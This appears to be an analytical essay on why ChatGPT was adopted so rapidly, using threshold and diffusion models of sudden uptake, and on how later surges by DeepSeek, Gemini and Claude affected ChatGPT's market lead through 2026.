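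Chatbots also existed before ChatGPT, including Google's Meena and LaMDA. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of an interview with Schulman, describes them as more specialised for chat, with personas, and better suited to fun than to practical jobs such as reorganising code. Google never released Meena, and by late 2022 it was letting only a limited number of people try LaMDA, so we can't know how LaMDA would have done with the general public.

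In August 2022, Meta opened a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to people in the United States, but it never became a mass product. In November, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta put up a public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it within days after users showed it producing confident nonsense. BlenderBot 3 was free, conversational and open to anyone in the country, so those features can't have been enough for mass adoption without a sufficiently good model.

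GPT-3 looked like a tool for developers, which was a larger obstacle than its price. To find out whether it was useful to them, people had to know what an API was, or at least open an account on a site full of technical settings. The price can't have put many people off, since an answer cost less than a cent.

OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, is a useful comparison because its results were as surprising as ChatGPT's and as easy to show to friends. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company was admitting 1,000 people a week in April 2022. It then introduced pricing, which let it admit more than a million, and by September DALL·E had over 1.5 million users. So a paid product could reach a million people, and much of DALL·E's slow start came from OpenAI's limits on access. ChatGPT, which was free and had no waitlist, reached a million users in five days.

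People shared what ChatGPT wrote, and Schulman remembers a Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the launch. According to Similarweb figures in Wodecki's report, 64% of desktop visits in January came directly to the site, 22% came through links from other sites, and display advertising was the least-used channel. That fits a product that spread by word of mouth, although direct visits also include those from people returning to the site.

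GPT-3's poems had impressed Hacker News earlier that same week, but sharing alone had not been enough to make GPT-3 spread. I think ChatGPT spread because someone who saw a good screenshot could try it for free a minute later and then post a screenshot of their own. To try GPT-3, they first had to become a developer or find an app that used it. Free access and sharing each made the other more effective, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the surge.

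Finally, ChatGPT may have come at a good moment. Language models had been improving for two years while most people paid no attention, so the public's idea of what they could do was badly out of date. On this view, if ChatGPT hadn't surprised people, another product would have, perhaps GPT-4 a few months later. OpenAI seems to have felt some urgency, since by Willison's reading of the New York Times account, it released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. This explanation is difficult to test because the surprise can only happen once. If it's correct, later chatbots should have been less likely to cause the same reaction, however good they were.

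### The argument over how much RLHF mattered

AI safety researchers soon began arguing in public about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's spread. The question mattered to them because some of them had developed the technique to make models safer, and critics wondered whether it had mainly helped to start a commercial race.

Those who gave RLHF most of the credit argued that it was roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Critics of the safety work added that only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI, had their own systems for training models this way. Earlier chatbots had got their makers into trouble by saying offensive things. RLHF gave companies much finer control over this, so a cautious company could release a chatbot to the public.

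One of the researchers who had worked on RLHF disagreed. In this account, text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement on text-davinci-002. It mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as an assistant for ordinary people, made it easy to access, and released it to a public that hadn't noticed how good the models already were. The researcher also thought that training on well-written example dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect, and that earlier chatbots had fallen short mostly because their base models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

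The main question is whether OpenAI could have made a product about as good from example dialogues alone. The InstructGPT experiment provides some evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues used the supervised model from step 1 as their baseline. This baseline was already better than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, but labelers preferred the full RLHF model to it about 73% of the time. So reinforcement learning added a good deal beyond the example answers, at least with the 13,000 or so prompts OpenAI had for the first step.

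That counts against the idea that RLHF was a detail, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT would have failed without it. Labelers who see two answers side by side can notice differences that wouldn't stop anyone from using the worse one. A person who had never used a chatbot could compare ChatGPT only with a search engine. In Fedus's account, the conversational data also had a "big positive impact" on ChatGPT, which complicates the claim that RLHF was the only real difference. Those conversations were a change in training data, and OpenAI could have used them with either training method.

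I think RLHF made the model pleasant and predictable enough to release, while the chat page and free access determined how many people tried it. The base model also improved between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so calling RLHF the only difference gives it credit for that improvement too.

### Trying ChatGPT and coming to rely on it

ChatGPT's launch is most relevant to two premises of the argument that AI labs can lose their lead suddenly. The first is that usefulness can rise sharply in one release, and the second is that many people then adopt the product within weeks.

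Whether usefulness rose sharply depends on the user. A programmer who already had an API account gained little when ChatGPT came out two days after text-davinci-003. For someone who would never have opened such an account, a language model went from being practically useless to being a free tool that could draft a letter or explain homework. Usefulness rose sharply for that person because ChatGPT removed the price and most of the effort, even though the model's test scores barely moved.

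The number of new users alone can't prove that ChatGPT was useful, because many of them came out of curiosity. Early users also weren't typical of the public. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that they were disproportionately male, and Similarweb listed software and computers among visitors' main interests. Changes in how people worked would be better evidence of usefulness, but those took longer than two months.

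*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looks for AI-assisted text in consumer complaints, company press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases. In the complaints and company releases, AI use surged about three or four months after ChatGPT's launch, which is fast by most standards but later than the surge in visits to ChatGPT's website. Growth levelled off in all four kinds of writing between the middle and end of 2023.

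Medical researchers were slower to adopt ChatGPT. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) treats frequent em dashes, which are common in language models' writing, as a sign of AI help in preprints on medRxiv. Their frequency in 2023 was almost the same as before ChatGPT, and most of the increase came in 2024 and 2025. If free access had been enough, the frequency should have jumped in 2023. The paper suggests that researchers were cautious and that the models had to get better before people would trust them with a manuscript, but its data can't separate those two causes. Punctuation is also a crude measure, since an author could use ChatGPT heavily and leave no extra dashes.

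*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 9.4% of students at one American liberal arts college had begun using AI for their studies before the spring of 2023, and 82.7% had by the autumn of 2024. These figures depend on students remembering when they started, and they leave out anyone who had tried AI and given it up. Still, very few of the eventual users started in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, even though students had an obvious use for a tool that writes essays.

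*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households, so its figures don't depend on people's memory. By the end of 2023, 9.3% of households had opened ChatGPT on a home computer at least once, and a year later 16.3% had. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time grew faster, from 0.14% to 0.40%, so either existing users were spending more time on it or newer users were using it more than earlier ones had. The records understate total use because they leave out phones and computers labelled as belonging to an employer. Pew surveys, which cover all devices, found that 18% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% had by February 2024.

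The evidence that people adopted ChatGPT quickly is therefore strong for first use and much weaker for regular use. Tens of millions of people tried it within weeks, but many more started one or two years later, when the models were better. For an AI lab hoping to overtake a rival, the early rush might matter less than whether people still use the product a year later.

Almost none of ChatGPT's early users were switching from another chatbot, so they had no old conversations to lose and no subscription to cancel. The launch therefore isn't evidence of how quickly users would leave an established product for a better one. People also study this launch because it was the industry's most successful. A fair estimate of how often a release causes a sudden surge would have to include less successful releases, such as BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, which came out in the same four months.

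## How a small gain in usefulness can cause a sudden rise in use

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, use rose far more than the underlying model had improved. This can happen in at least four ways. A slight improvement may bring a product up to a standard that many people share. It may compound over the steps of a long task. A few new users may lead others to copy them, who are then copied in turn. And a product can spread at once if people already own everything else they need to use it. Several of these usually occur together, but they differ in who adopts the product first, whether those people keep using it, and whether a rival with an equally good product would also gain users.

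### When quality passes people's own standards

Suppose each person starts using a product as soon as it reaches their quality threshold, the level at which it is good enough for them, regardless of what anyone else does. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday party has a low threshold, and a lawyer who wants a finished contract has a high one. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, most of them lie fairly near the average.

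Suppose quality improves in steps of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds are spread. When quality is two standard deviations below the average threshold, 2% of people use the product. One step later 16% do, then 50%, then 84%. The step from 16% to 50% brings in 34% of the population, while the step before it brought in 14%. A lab that improved its product at a steady rate would see little response for a long time, then a surge, then a slowdown.

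The surge is sharper if people have similar needs. If their thresholds were half as spread out, a step of the same size would raise adoption from 2% to 50%, and the next step would raise it to 98%. A company deciding whether to automate a single task is the extreme case, because it has only one threshold. A price cut can have the same effect as a gain in quality, since it brings in people who liked the product but didn't think it was worth the money.

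### When reliability compounds

An agent may need 20 steps to finish a task, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes without a mistake 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A gain of four percentage points looks small on a test of single steps, although it means one fifth as many mistakes. It matters most for long tasks:

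| Steps in the task | 95% right per step | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses this calculation to find the longest task a model can manage. If *p* is the accuracy per step and *s* is the success rate the user requires, the model can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of 50%, that gives 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

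A higher success rate can turn an agent from a waste of time into a way to save it. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and checking the agent's attempt takes 25 minutes. If the attempt is wrong, the user does the whole job by hand. With a success rate of 36%, the job takes an average of 63 minutes, which is longer than doing it by hand. With 82%, it takes 36 minutes. Use can jump without users changing their standards, because the agent has started to save them time. Coding agents in late 2025 are the usual example of agents becoming reliable enough for this to happen.

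The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go right, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. None of these assumptions holds for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired short words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best open-weight model tested, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the next best model.

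*h1* (2025) reports an even larger departure from the formula on chains of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Training on chains of up to three problems raised its success on chains of four from 7% to 16%. A lab could therefore train an agent to do much better at long tasks while hardly changing its score on short ones, and observers who watch only the short tests would miss the improvement.

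It is hard to forecast when an agent will be reliable enough for a given job. The research organisation METR measures agents by their time horizon. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an agent should complete with a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, but many jobs need 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. On that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes. Horizons were doubling every seven months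 at the time, so Ord estimated that agents would take about four years to go from 50% to 99% success on a given task.

Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that every model seemed to become less likely to fail as a task went on. Two curves that Hamilton compared fit the data about equally well, but one gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the other.

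Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these data can't show whether the failure rate really falls during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have steps that the agent gets right 99% of the time, and half have steps that it gets right 90% of the time. The agent gets through the first ten steps in 63% of tasks, and through the next ten in 75% of those. It appears to become more reliable during a task only because most of the hard tasks have already ended in failure.

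Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. With this much uncertainty about long tasks, a lab and its rivals may not know that the lab's agent is about to become useful for a job until customers try it.

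### When people copy one another

So far, we have treated each person's decision as independent of other people's. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyses decisions that depend on how many others have already acted. Its main example is riots, but the analysis also applies to strikes, rumours and new products. A person's social threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

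Imagine 100 people in a square whose social thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, one person breaks a window and nobody joins in. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

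Granovetter predicts the outcome for any group with the equation

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by round *t*, and *F* gives the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25, the result depends heavily on their spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100.

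The same equation can show the effect of a slightly better product. Suppose the average threshold is 25 users in every 100 people, with a standard deviation of 12. About 2% of people will use the product even if nobody else does, and use stops growing at 4%. If the lab then makes a small improvement, so that everyone's threshold falls by one and the average becomes 24, everyone eventually uses the product. Adoption takes ten rounds to reach 11% and is 14% in round 11, but it reaches 82% in round 14. Someone looking for the cause of the surge would naturally examine rounds 12 and 13, long after the improvement that made it possible.

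Chance also affects how far adoption spreads. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where social thresholds are spread evenly. There is a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0, and a 14% chance that it contains exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1, so in about half of crowds, no more than one person riots. Similarly, two equally good chatbots could end up with very different numbers of users because of who happened to see them first.

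Frank Bass proposed a smoother account of copying in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven consumer durables. In the Bass model,

*F*′ = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, and *F*′ is how fast that share is growing. The constant *p* is the rate at which people adopt without the influence of earlier users, for example because of advertising, and *q* is the strength of imitation. The factor (1 − *F*) is the share who haven't adopted yet and so still can.

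*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives average values of about 0.4 to 0.5 for *q* and less than 0.03 for *p*. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.5 per year, adoption initially grows by one percentage point a year. It grows by 5.4 points a year once 10% have adopted, and by 13 points a year near the halfway mark. After eight years, 53% have adopted, compared with 8% without imitation (*q* = 0).

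That is far slower than ChatGPT's growth. If the same two constants applied per week, 53% would adopt in eight weeks, and the curve would have the same shape. Free access and easily shared screenshots could plausibly make copying much faster.

The Bass model explains why growth accelerates, but a slightly higher *q* (the imitation coefficient) speeds it up only slightly, and everyone in the market eventually adopts as long as *p* (the innovation coefficient) is above zero. In Granovetter's model, adoption can stall indefinitely, but a small change can restart it. Granovetter's model better fits a product that has few users for years and then spreads widely after a minor update.

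### When the complements are already in place

A complement is something else that a product needs in order to be useful, as a car needs roads. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman recalls being startled by how quickly the World Wide Web became a household name in the 1990s. Newman thinks it spread fast because its complements already existed. Homes and offices had computers, many with modems that used existing telephone lines. People also wanted services that the Web could offer before it arrived.

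AI had a similar start, because most work that isn't physical had long since moved from paper to computers. Newman says that much of what was needed to supply AI was also in place. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily adapt them for AI. Vast amounts of digital text to train on already existed. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

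However good an AI product is, its complements (the other things people need in order to use it) limit how many people can adopt it at once. Suppose an office needs digital records, a fast connection and software that works with the product. If 90% of offices have each of these, and having one doesn't affect the chance of having another, 73% have all three and can start this week. If only half have each, 13% can start, and the rest have to buy something else first.

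These complements existed for years before ChatGPT, so something else must give people a reason to adopt AI products when they do. Complements can also run short after a surge begins. According to Newman, demand for agents was growing faster than computing capacity in 2026, so AI companies, especially Anthropic, tightened usage limits or began charging by usage.

### How data could separate the four

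Each mechanism leaves different traces:

| Mechanism | Who adopts first | Whether use lasts | Whether a rival's equal product gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality thresholds | People with easy needs | Yes, while quality holds | Yes, from the day of release |
| Compounding reliability | People whose tasks have just become long enough to hand over | Yes, while whole tasks keep succeeding | Only if it is equal on long tasks as well as short tests |
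| Copying | People who need little company, then their contacts | Not always, since departures can spread too | Much less, if people copy the choice of brand |
| Complements in place | People who already have the equipment and data | Yes, unless a complement runs short | Yes, if it works with the same equipment |

The timing of growth can help show whether people adopt a product because it has passed their quality thresholds or because they are copying other users. If only thresholds mattered, use would jump at each release and stay flat until the next. Copying can keep use growing for months while the product stays the same. ChatGPT's audience kept growing fast in its second month without a comparable improvement in the product, which suggests copying. However, the same thing would happen if people took time to hear about a product that had already passed their thresholds.

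Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, shows that different forms of social influence leave recognizable patterns in the adoption curve, however much people differ. If people adopt on contact with an earlier user, as in the Bass model, growth can't accelerate after half the population has adopted, but it can if people adopt once enough others have. If people wait to see good results from earlier users, growth must slow at the beginning, because the initial optimists run out before there is much evidence to persuade anyone else.

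These patterns in the adoption curve can rule out an explanation but can't prove one. Young notes that when an outside change such as a falling price drives adoption, the curve can take almost any form. A steady rise in model quality would be another such change. It's also hard to tell when a new product has reached half its eventual users, because nobody yet knows how many it will have.

More detailed data would help distinguish these explanations. An AI company could check whether new use after a release is concentrated in long tasks, as compounding reliability predicts, or spread over tasks of every length. If two similar universities got the same product in the same week and use rose suddenly at only one, copying would be the likely reason. If the product's quality fell, people with quality thresholds would leave in order of how strict their standards were, strictest first, whereas if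 people were copying each other, a few departures could lead to many more.

The best test of whether a lead will last is a rival's release of an equal product. If many of the leader's new users joined for quality alone, the rival should start winning similar customers at once. If it wins almost none, the likely reasons are that customers copy each other, act out of habit or would lose something by switching.

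### Trying a product and depending on it

A serious objection to the idea of sudden adoption is that user counts give the same weight to someone who once asked for a poem and someone who works with an agent all day. According to this objection, curiosity can lead many people to try a product within weeks, but deep use, meaning regular use for work they would otherwise do another way, takes years.

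ChatGPT's early history supports this, since household browsing records and medical preprints both suggest that heavier use built up long after the first rush.

Young's analysis offers a reason for the delay. People can try a free chatbot because a friend mentioned it, but changing how they work is riskier, so it makes sense to wait for other people's results. Those can take a long time. Young gives the example of a new crop, which farmers plant once a season and can judge only at the end of it. A firm that uses AI to prepare its annual accounts would face a similar wait.

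AI may also be less reliable in real work than tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths expected from models' benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the expected lengths were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Both companies have strong reasons to use AI extensively and know how to do it. If their own work is that much messier than the tests, an agent that seems ready for a job may be well short of most firms' thresholds.

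Data from 2026 suggest that deep use can also rise suddenly in some occupations. Epoch AI reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. These researchers had been able to use AI for years, so the increase reflects more use per person rather than a rush of first-time users. Programmers were well placed to increase their use quickly because their work is already digital and they can often find out within minutes whether a piece of code runs, which helps them learn quickly whether an agent is useful.

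OpenAI's researchers aren't typical users, since they work at the company that makes the agent. More spending doesn't necessarily mean more finished work, and spending can't keep doubling every month for long, because it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But people outside AI labs also use agents heavily. Newman estimates that a software engineer running several agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year, and reports that some engineers spend hundreds of dollars a day on agents.

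If an engineer uses as much AI in one working day as a casual user does in a year, then an engineer who works 250 days a year uses as much as 250 casual users. Total use can therefore rise suddenly with very few new customers.

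## Later surges in consumer use, and why ChatGPT stayed first

Consumer use of several AI products has risen suddenly since ChatGPT's launch, and most of those products belonged to OpenAI's rivals. ChatGPT still had the largest audience of any chatbot in November 2026. A rival can surge without displacing the leader if its new users leave or keep using the leader's product as well.

### DeepSeek's app in January 2025

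The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone use it in a free app. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, but the price mattered more to most people. OpenAI kept o1 for paying subscribers, so people on ChatGPT's free plan had not used a reasoning model there. R1 also showed users the reasoning behind its answers, which was unusual at the time (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

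Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the top free download in Apple's US store. Taboga notes that share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after the first adoption figures came out. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value over those days. The drop put DeepSeek on front pages, which presumably brought in more users.

It is hard to tell how many of them stayed. The analytics company Statcounter counts how often people click through from a chatbot to another website. In Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), DeepSeek's share of those clicks rises from 0.9% in April 2025 to 2.7% in August, then drops to 0.2% in September and almost nothing in October. Users rarely leave that abruptly, so DeepSeek may simply have stopped passing on the information that identifies where a click came from. (Statcounter leaves out Grok, xAI's chatbot, because it doesn't pass this on.)

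Other data suggest that DeepSeek kept a large audience. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of research by the app analytics firm Sensor Tower, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. Much of DeepSeek's share was probably in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek received 73% of web visits there to seven assistants.

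Elsewhere, DeepSeek did not visibly slow ChatGPT's growth. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August, or about 50 million more each month. OpenAI also responded to R1 eleven days after its release by giving free users its own reasoning model, o3-mini.

### ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025

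OpenAI set off the next surge on March 25, 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. ChatGPT could already make pictures with DALL·E, but the new generator followed detailed instructions much better and could write legible text inside an image. People used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and the results spread widely on social media. As in 2022, anyone who liked a picture could try to make one and share it.

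Demand was so high that OpenAI delayed the feature for free users and limited how much people could use it. Even so, by the company's count, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week.

The total number of ChatGPT users also rose, but no faster than expected without the image generator. Google's *AI has transformed the tech industry* reports that ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users in early 2025. At 50 million new users a month, it would have reached that level in the spring anyway. The image generator may have sustained that growth, or it may have mostly entertained people who already used ChatGPT.

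People kept using the image generator after the craze. In November 2026 users were making 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products. That is about 1.25 images per weekly user, compared with about 1.4 at the height of the craze. OpenAI has improved the generator several times since, so it may have become more useful even as its novelty may have worn off.

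### Gemini from August 2025

Google's Gemini had a similar surge in late August 2025 from a new feature, an image editor nicknamed Nano Banana, which could change a photograph while keeping the people in it recognisable. It had another soon after from a better model, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November and which briefly led the ECI.

Epoch AI reports that Gemini's monthly users rose by about 30% between August and November, while ChatGPT's rose by 5%. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose again in late November, after the new model's release. In Statcounter's data, Gemini's share of clicks rose from 2.2% in August to 3.0% in November and 7.2% in January, which makes the second surge look much larger than the first. However, people editing photos have little reason to click through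 to a website, so this measure would miss most of the use that the image editor attracted.

These users stayed, or Google found others to replace them. Gemini had about 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 750 million in February 2026 and 1 billion on August 11, according to *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026). It gained about 40 million users a month both before and after February. Google was also building Gemini into more of its products, and growth this steady seems to come more from distribution than from any one release.

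Gemini did cut into ChatGPT's share, most clearly in the United States. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Lead Is Contracting as AI Competition Intensifies* gives figures from the analytics firm Apptopia on daily users of chatbot apps. ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.1%, and Grok's from 1.6% to 15.2%. Fortune (2026) treated this as a possible problem for OpenAI's plan to go public.

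But Apptopia also found that the whole market had grown by 152%. If that figure refers to the same daily users, ChatGPT's American app audience grew by about 65% in the year it lost 24 percentage points of market share.

ChatGPT was on course to reach a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after growth slowed in the autumn of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. The report blames both competition from rivals and the backlash against GPT-5. Gemini has overtaken ChatGPT in at least one country, Italy, where it had 44.8% of web visits to ChatGPT's 43.5% in October 2026, by Momentic's figures.

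### Claude and the Pentagon in March 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. OpenAI then signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and some users began a "QuitGPT" protest. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT had become better or cheaper, so this is the clearest case of a surge in use that began with publicity.

Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. In the week of March 9, Americans removed the ChatGPT app at about three times the usual rate, and many appeared to switch to Claude. ChatGPT then regained its lead in downloads and held it every day until at least June, though by a much smaller margin than before.

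Most of the rise lasted after the protest ended. Claude's share of Statcounter's clicks was 0.9% in January, 2.9% in March and 2.7% in April. In April, Claude still had nearly nine tenths of the gain it had made by March, or about two thirds of the gain it had made by its peak week in mid-March. Some of that gain would have happened without the protest, because Claude's share was already rising in February. Anthropic was also spending about thirteen times as much on advertising in the United States as it had a year earlier.

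Claude's later growth was larger than the March surge. According to 林, its share of visits to AI websites rose from 2.3% in October 2025 to 11.5% in October 2026. A week of angry headlines can hardly explain a rise that continued for another seven months, especially as Claude was also winning business customers. Claude had started from a low base. The Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports that 6% of American adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT, based on a survey from the week before the protest began.

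### ChatGPT's own surge in autumn 2026

ChatGPT had the largest rise of 2026 by number of users. According to Fry in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), 200 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users had joined since early September. That increase is as large as ChatGPT's entire weekly audience in the second half of 2024. Over the previous year, it had been adding fewer than 20 million users a month.

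OpenAI has not explained the change. ChatGPT's voice mode now has 250 million weekly users, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and a better image generator in September. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use had been flat for a year and began to rise again in July, so the September releases can't be the whole cause.

The leader can have a surge in use just as easily as a challenger can, which matters for the argument that leaders can fall suddenly. OpenAI can tell more users about a new feature than anyone else can, and those users already have the app.

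### How ChatGPT can have both 46% and 81% of the market

ChatGPT is first on all the usual measures, but the size of its lead varies widely between them. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reports that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market in May 2026, with Gemini on 27.7% and Claude on 10.3%. These figures come from Sensor Tower and count the people who use each product in an app or on the web. The estimate of more than 81% in September comes from the marketing agency Graphite, which counts how often people use six chatbots. No rival reached 10% on that measure.

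The two estimates are compatible, because people who use several chatbots don't use them equally. Suppose one person has ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on their phone. In a month they use the ChatGPT app 70 times and its website 10 times. They use Gemini's app and website 6 times each, and Claude's 4 times each. They installed Claude this month and already had the other two. Here is how the different measures would divide this one person:

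| What the measure counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of each product | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Website visits | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Website visits and app sessions | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| New downloads | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Real users show the same pattern. According to Huang, ChatGPT's users spend about 215 minutes a month with it, while Claude's users spend 120 and Gemini's 100. By Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT has 55% of the three products' users. Multiplying users by minutes gives it 71% of the total time spent.

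Most of the remaining difference comes from phones. Momentic counts 10.7 billion visits to seven chatbot websites in October 2026, of which ChatGPT received 56.6%, or about 6 billion. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions on websites and apps together in September, so about nine tenths of them must have been in the app. Subtracting the web visits from Graphite's totals leaves ChatGPT with roughly 85% of app sessions. The two counts cover slightly different months and products, but the difference between 57% on the web and 85% in apps is too large for that to matter much.

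Graphite's method probably overstates ChatGPT's share somewhat. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* explains that a website visit lasts until the user has been inactive for half an hour, so several quick questions count as one visit. App sessions have no such rule, so someone who opens an app five times in ten minutes may count five times. This favours whichever product people use most on their phones. Graphite also could not check the app data, and it left out some apps with too little data. Its chief executive, who wrote the study, sells services that help companies appear in AI answers and so gains if AI use looks large, but this gives no obvious reason to exaggerate ChatGPT's share.

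Sensor Tower's measure has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't account for how often each person uses a product. ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users at the time. If they made up 46.4% of the market, the market had about 2.4 billion users, and that total must count many people two or three times.

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |
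| Clicks to other websites (Statcounter) | April 2026 | 77% | 9% | 3% |
| Users of apps and websites (TechRadar) | May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Website visits and app sessions (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Website visits (林) | October 2026 | 56% | 24% | 12% |

ChatGPT's share has fallen on every measure with a long enough history to show a trend. Even in Graphite's data, it fell from 89% of sessions at the end of 2025 to 81% in September 2026, although part of that drop came from adding DeepSeek to the comparison. On the web, Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* shows it falling from about 76% of visits in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly flat over that period, so rivals took nearly all the growth but few of the existing visits. ChatGPT's web share has since recovered a little.

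All these counts leave out much of how people use Google's AI. Google's figure of a billion monthly Gemini users doesn't cover Gemini in Gmail or Google Docs, or AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, which has also passed a billion users. Google hasn't said how much these groups overlap, so it might already reach more people with conversational AI than OpenAI does. ChatGPT is the most-used chatbot that people go to on purpose. Whether that makes it the leader depends on whether one counts AI answers that appear in products people were already using.

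### What keeps people using ChatGPT

Many people use more than one chatbot. In Pew's survey, the percentages of American adults who use each of the seven chatbots it asked about add up to 116%. Since many adults use none, those who do must often use two or more. Web traffic shows the same pattern. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI team, counts only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because users of any other chatbot almost always use one of those three as well.

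This makes it easy for a rival to gain users quickly but hard for it to displace the leader. Someone can try Nano Banana right away for free and still ask ChatGPT what to make for dinner, so the rival gains a user without ChatGPT losing one. To become the most used, the rival then has to get this person to switch for one kind of question after another.

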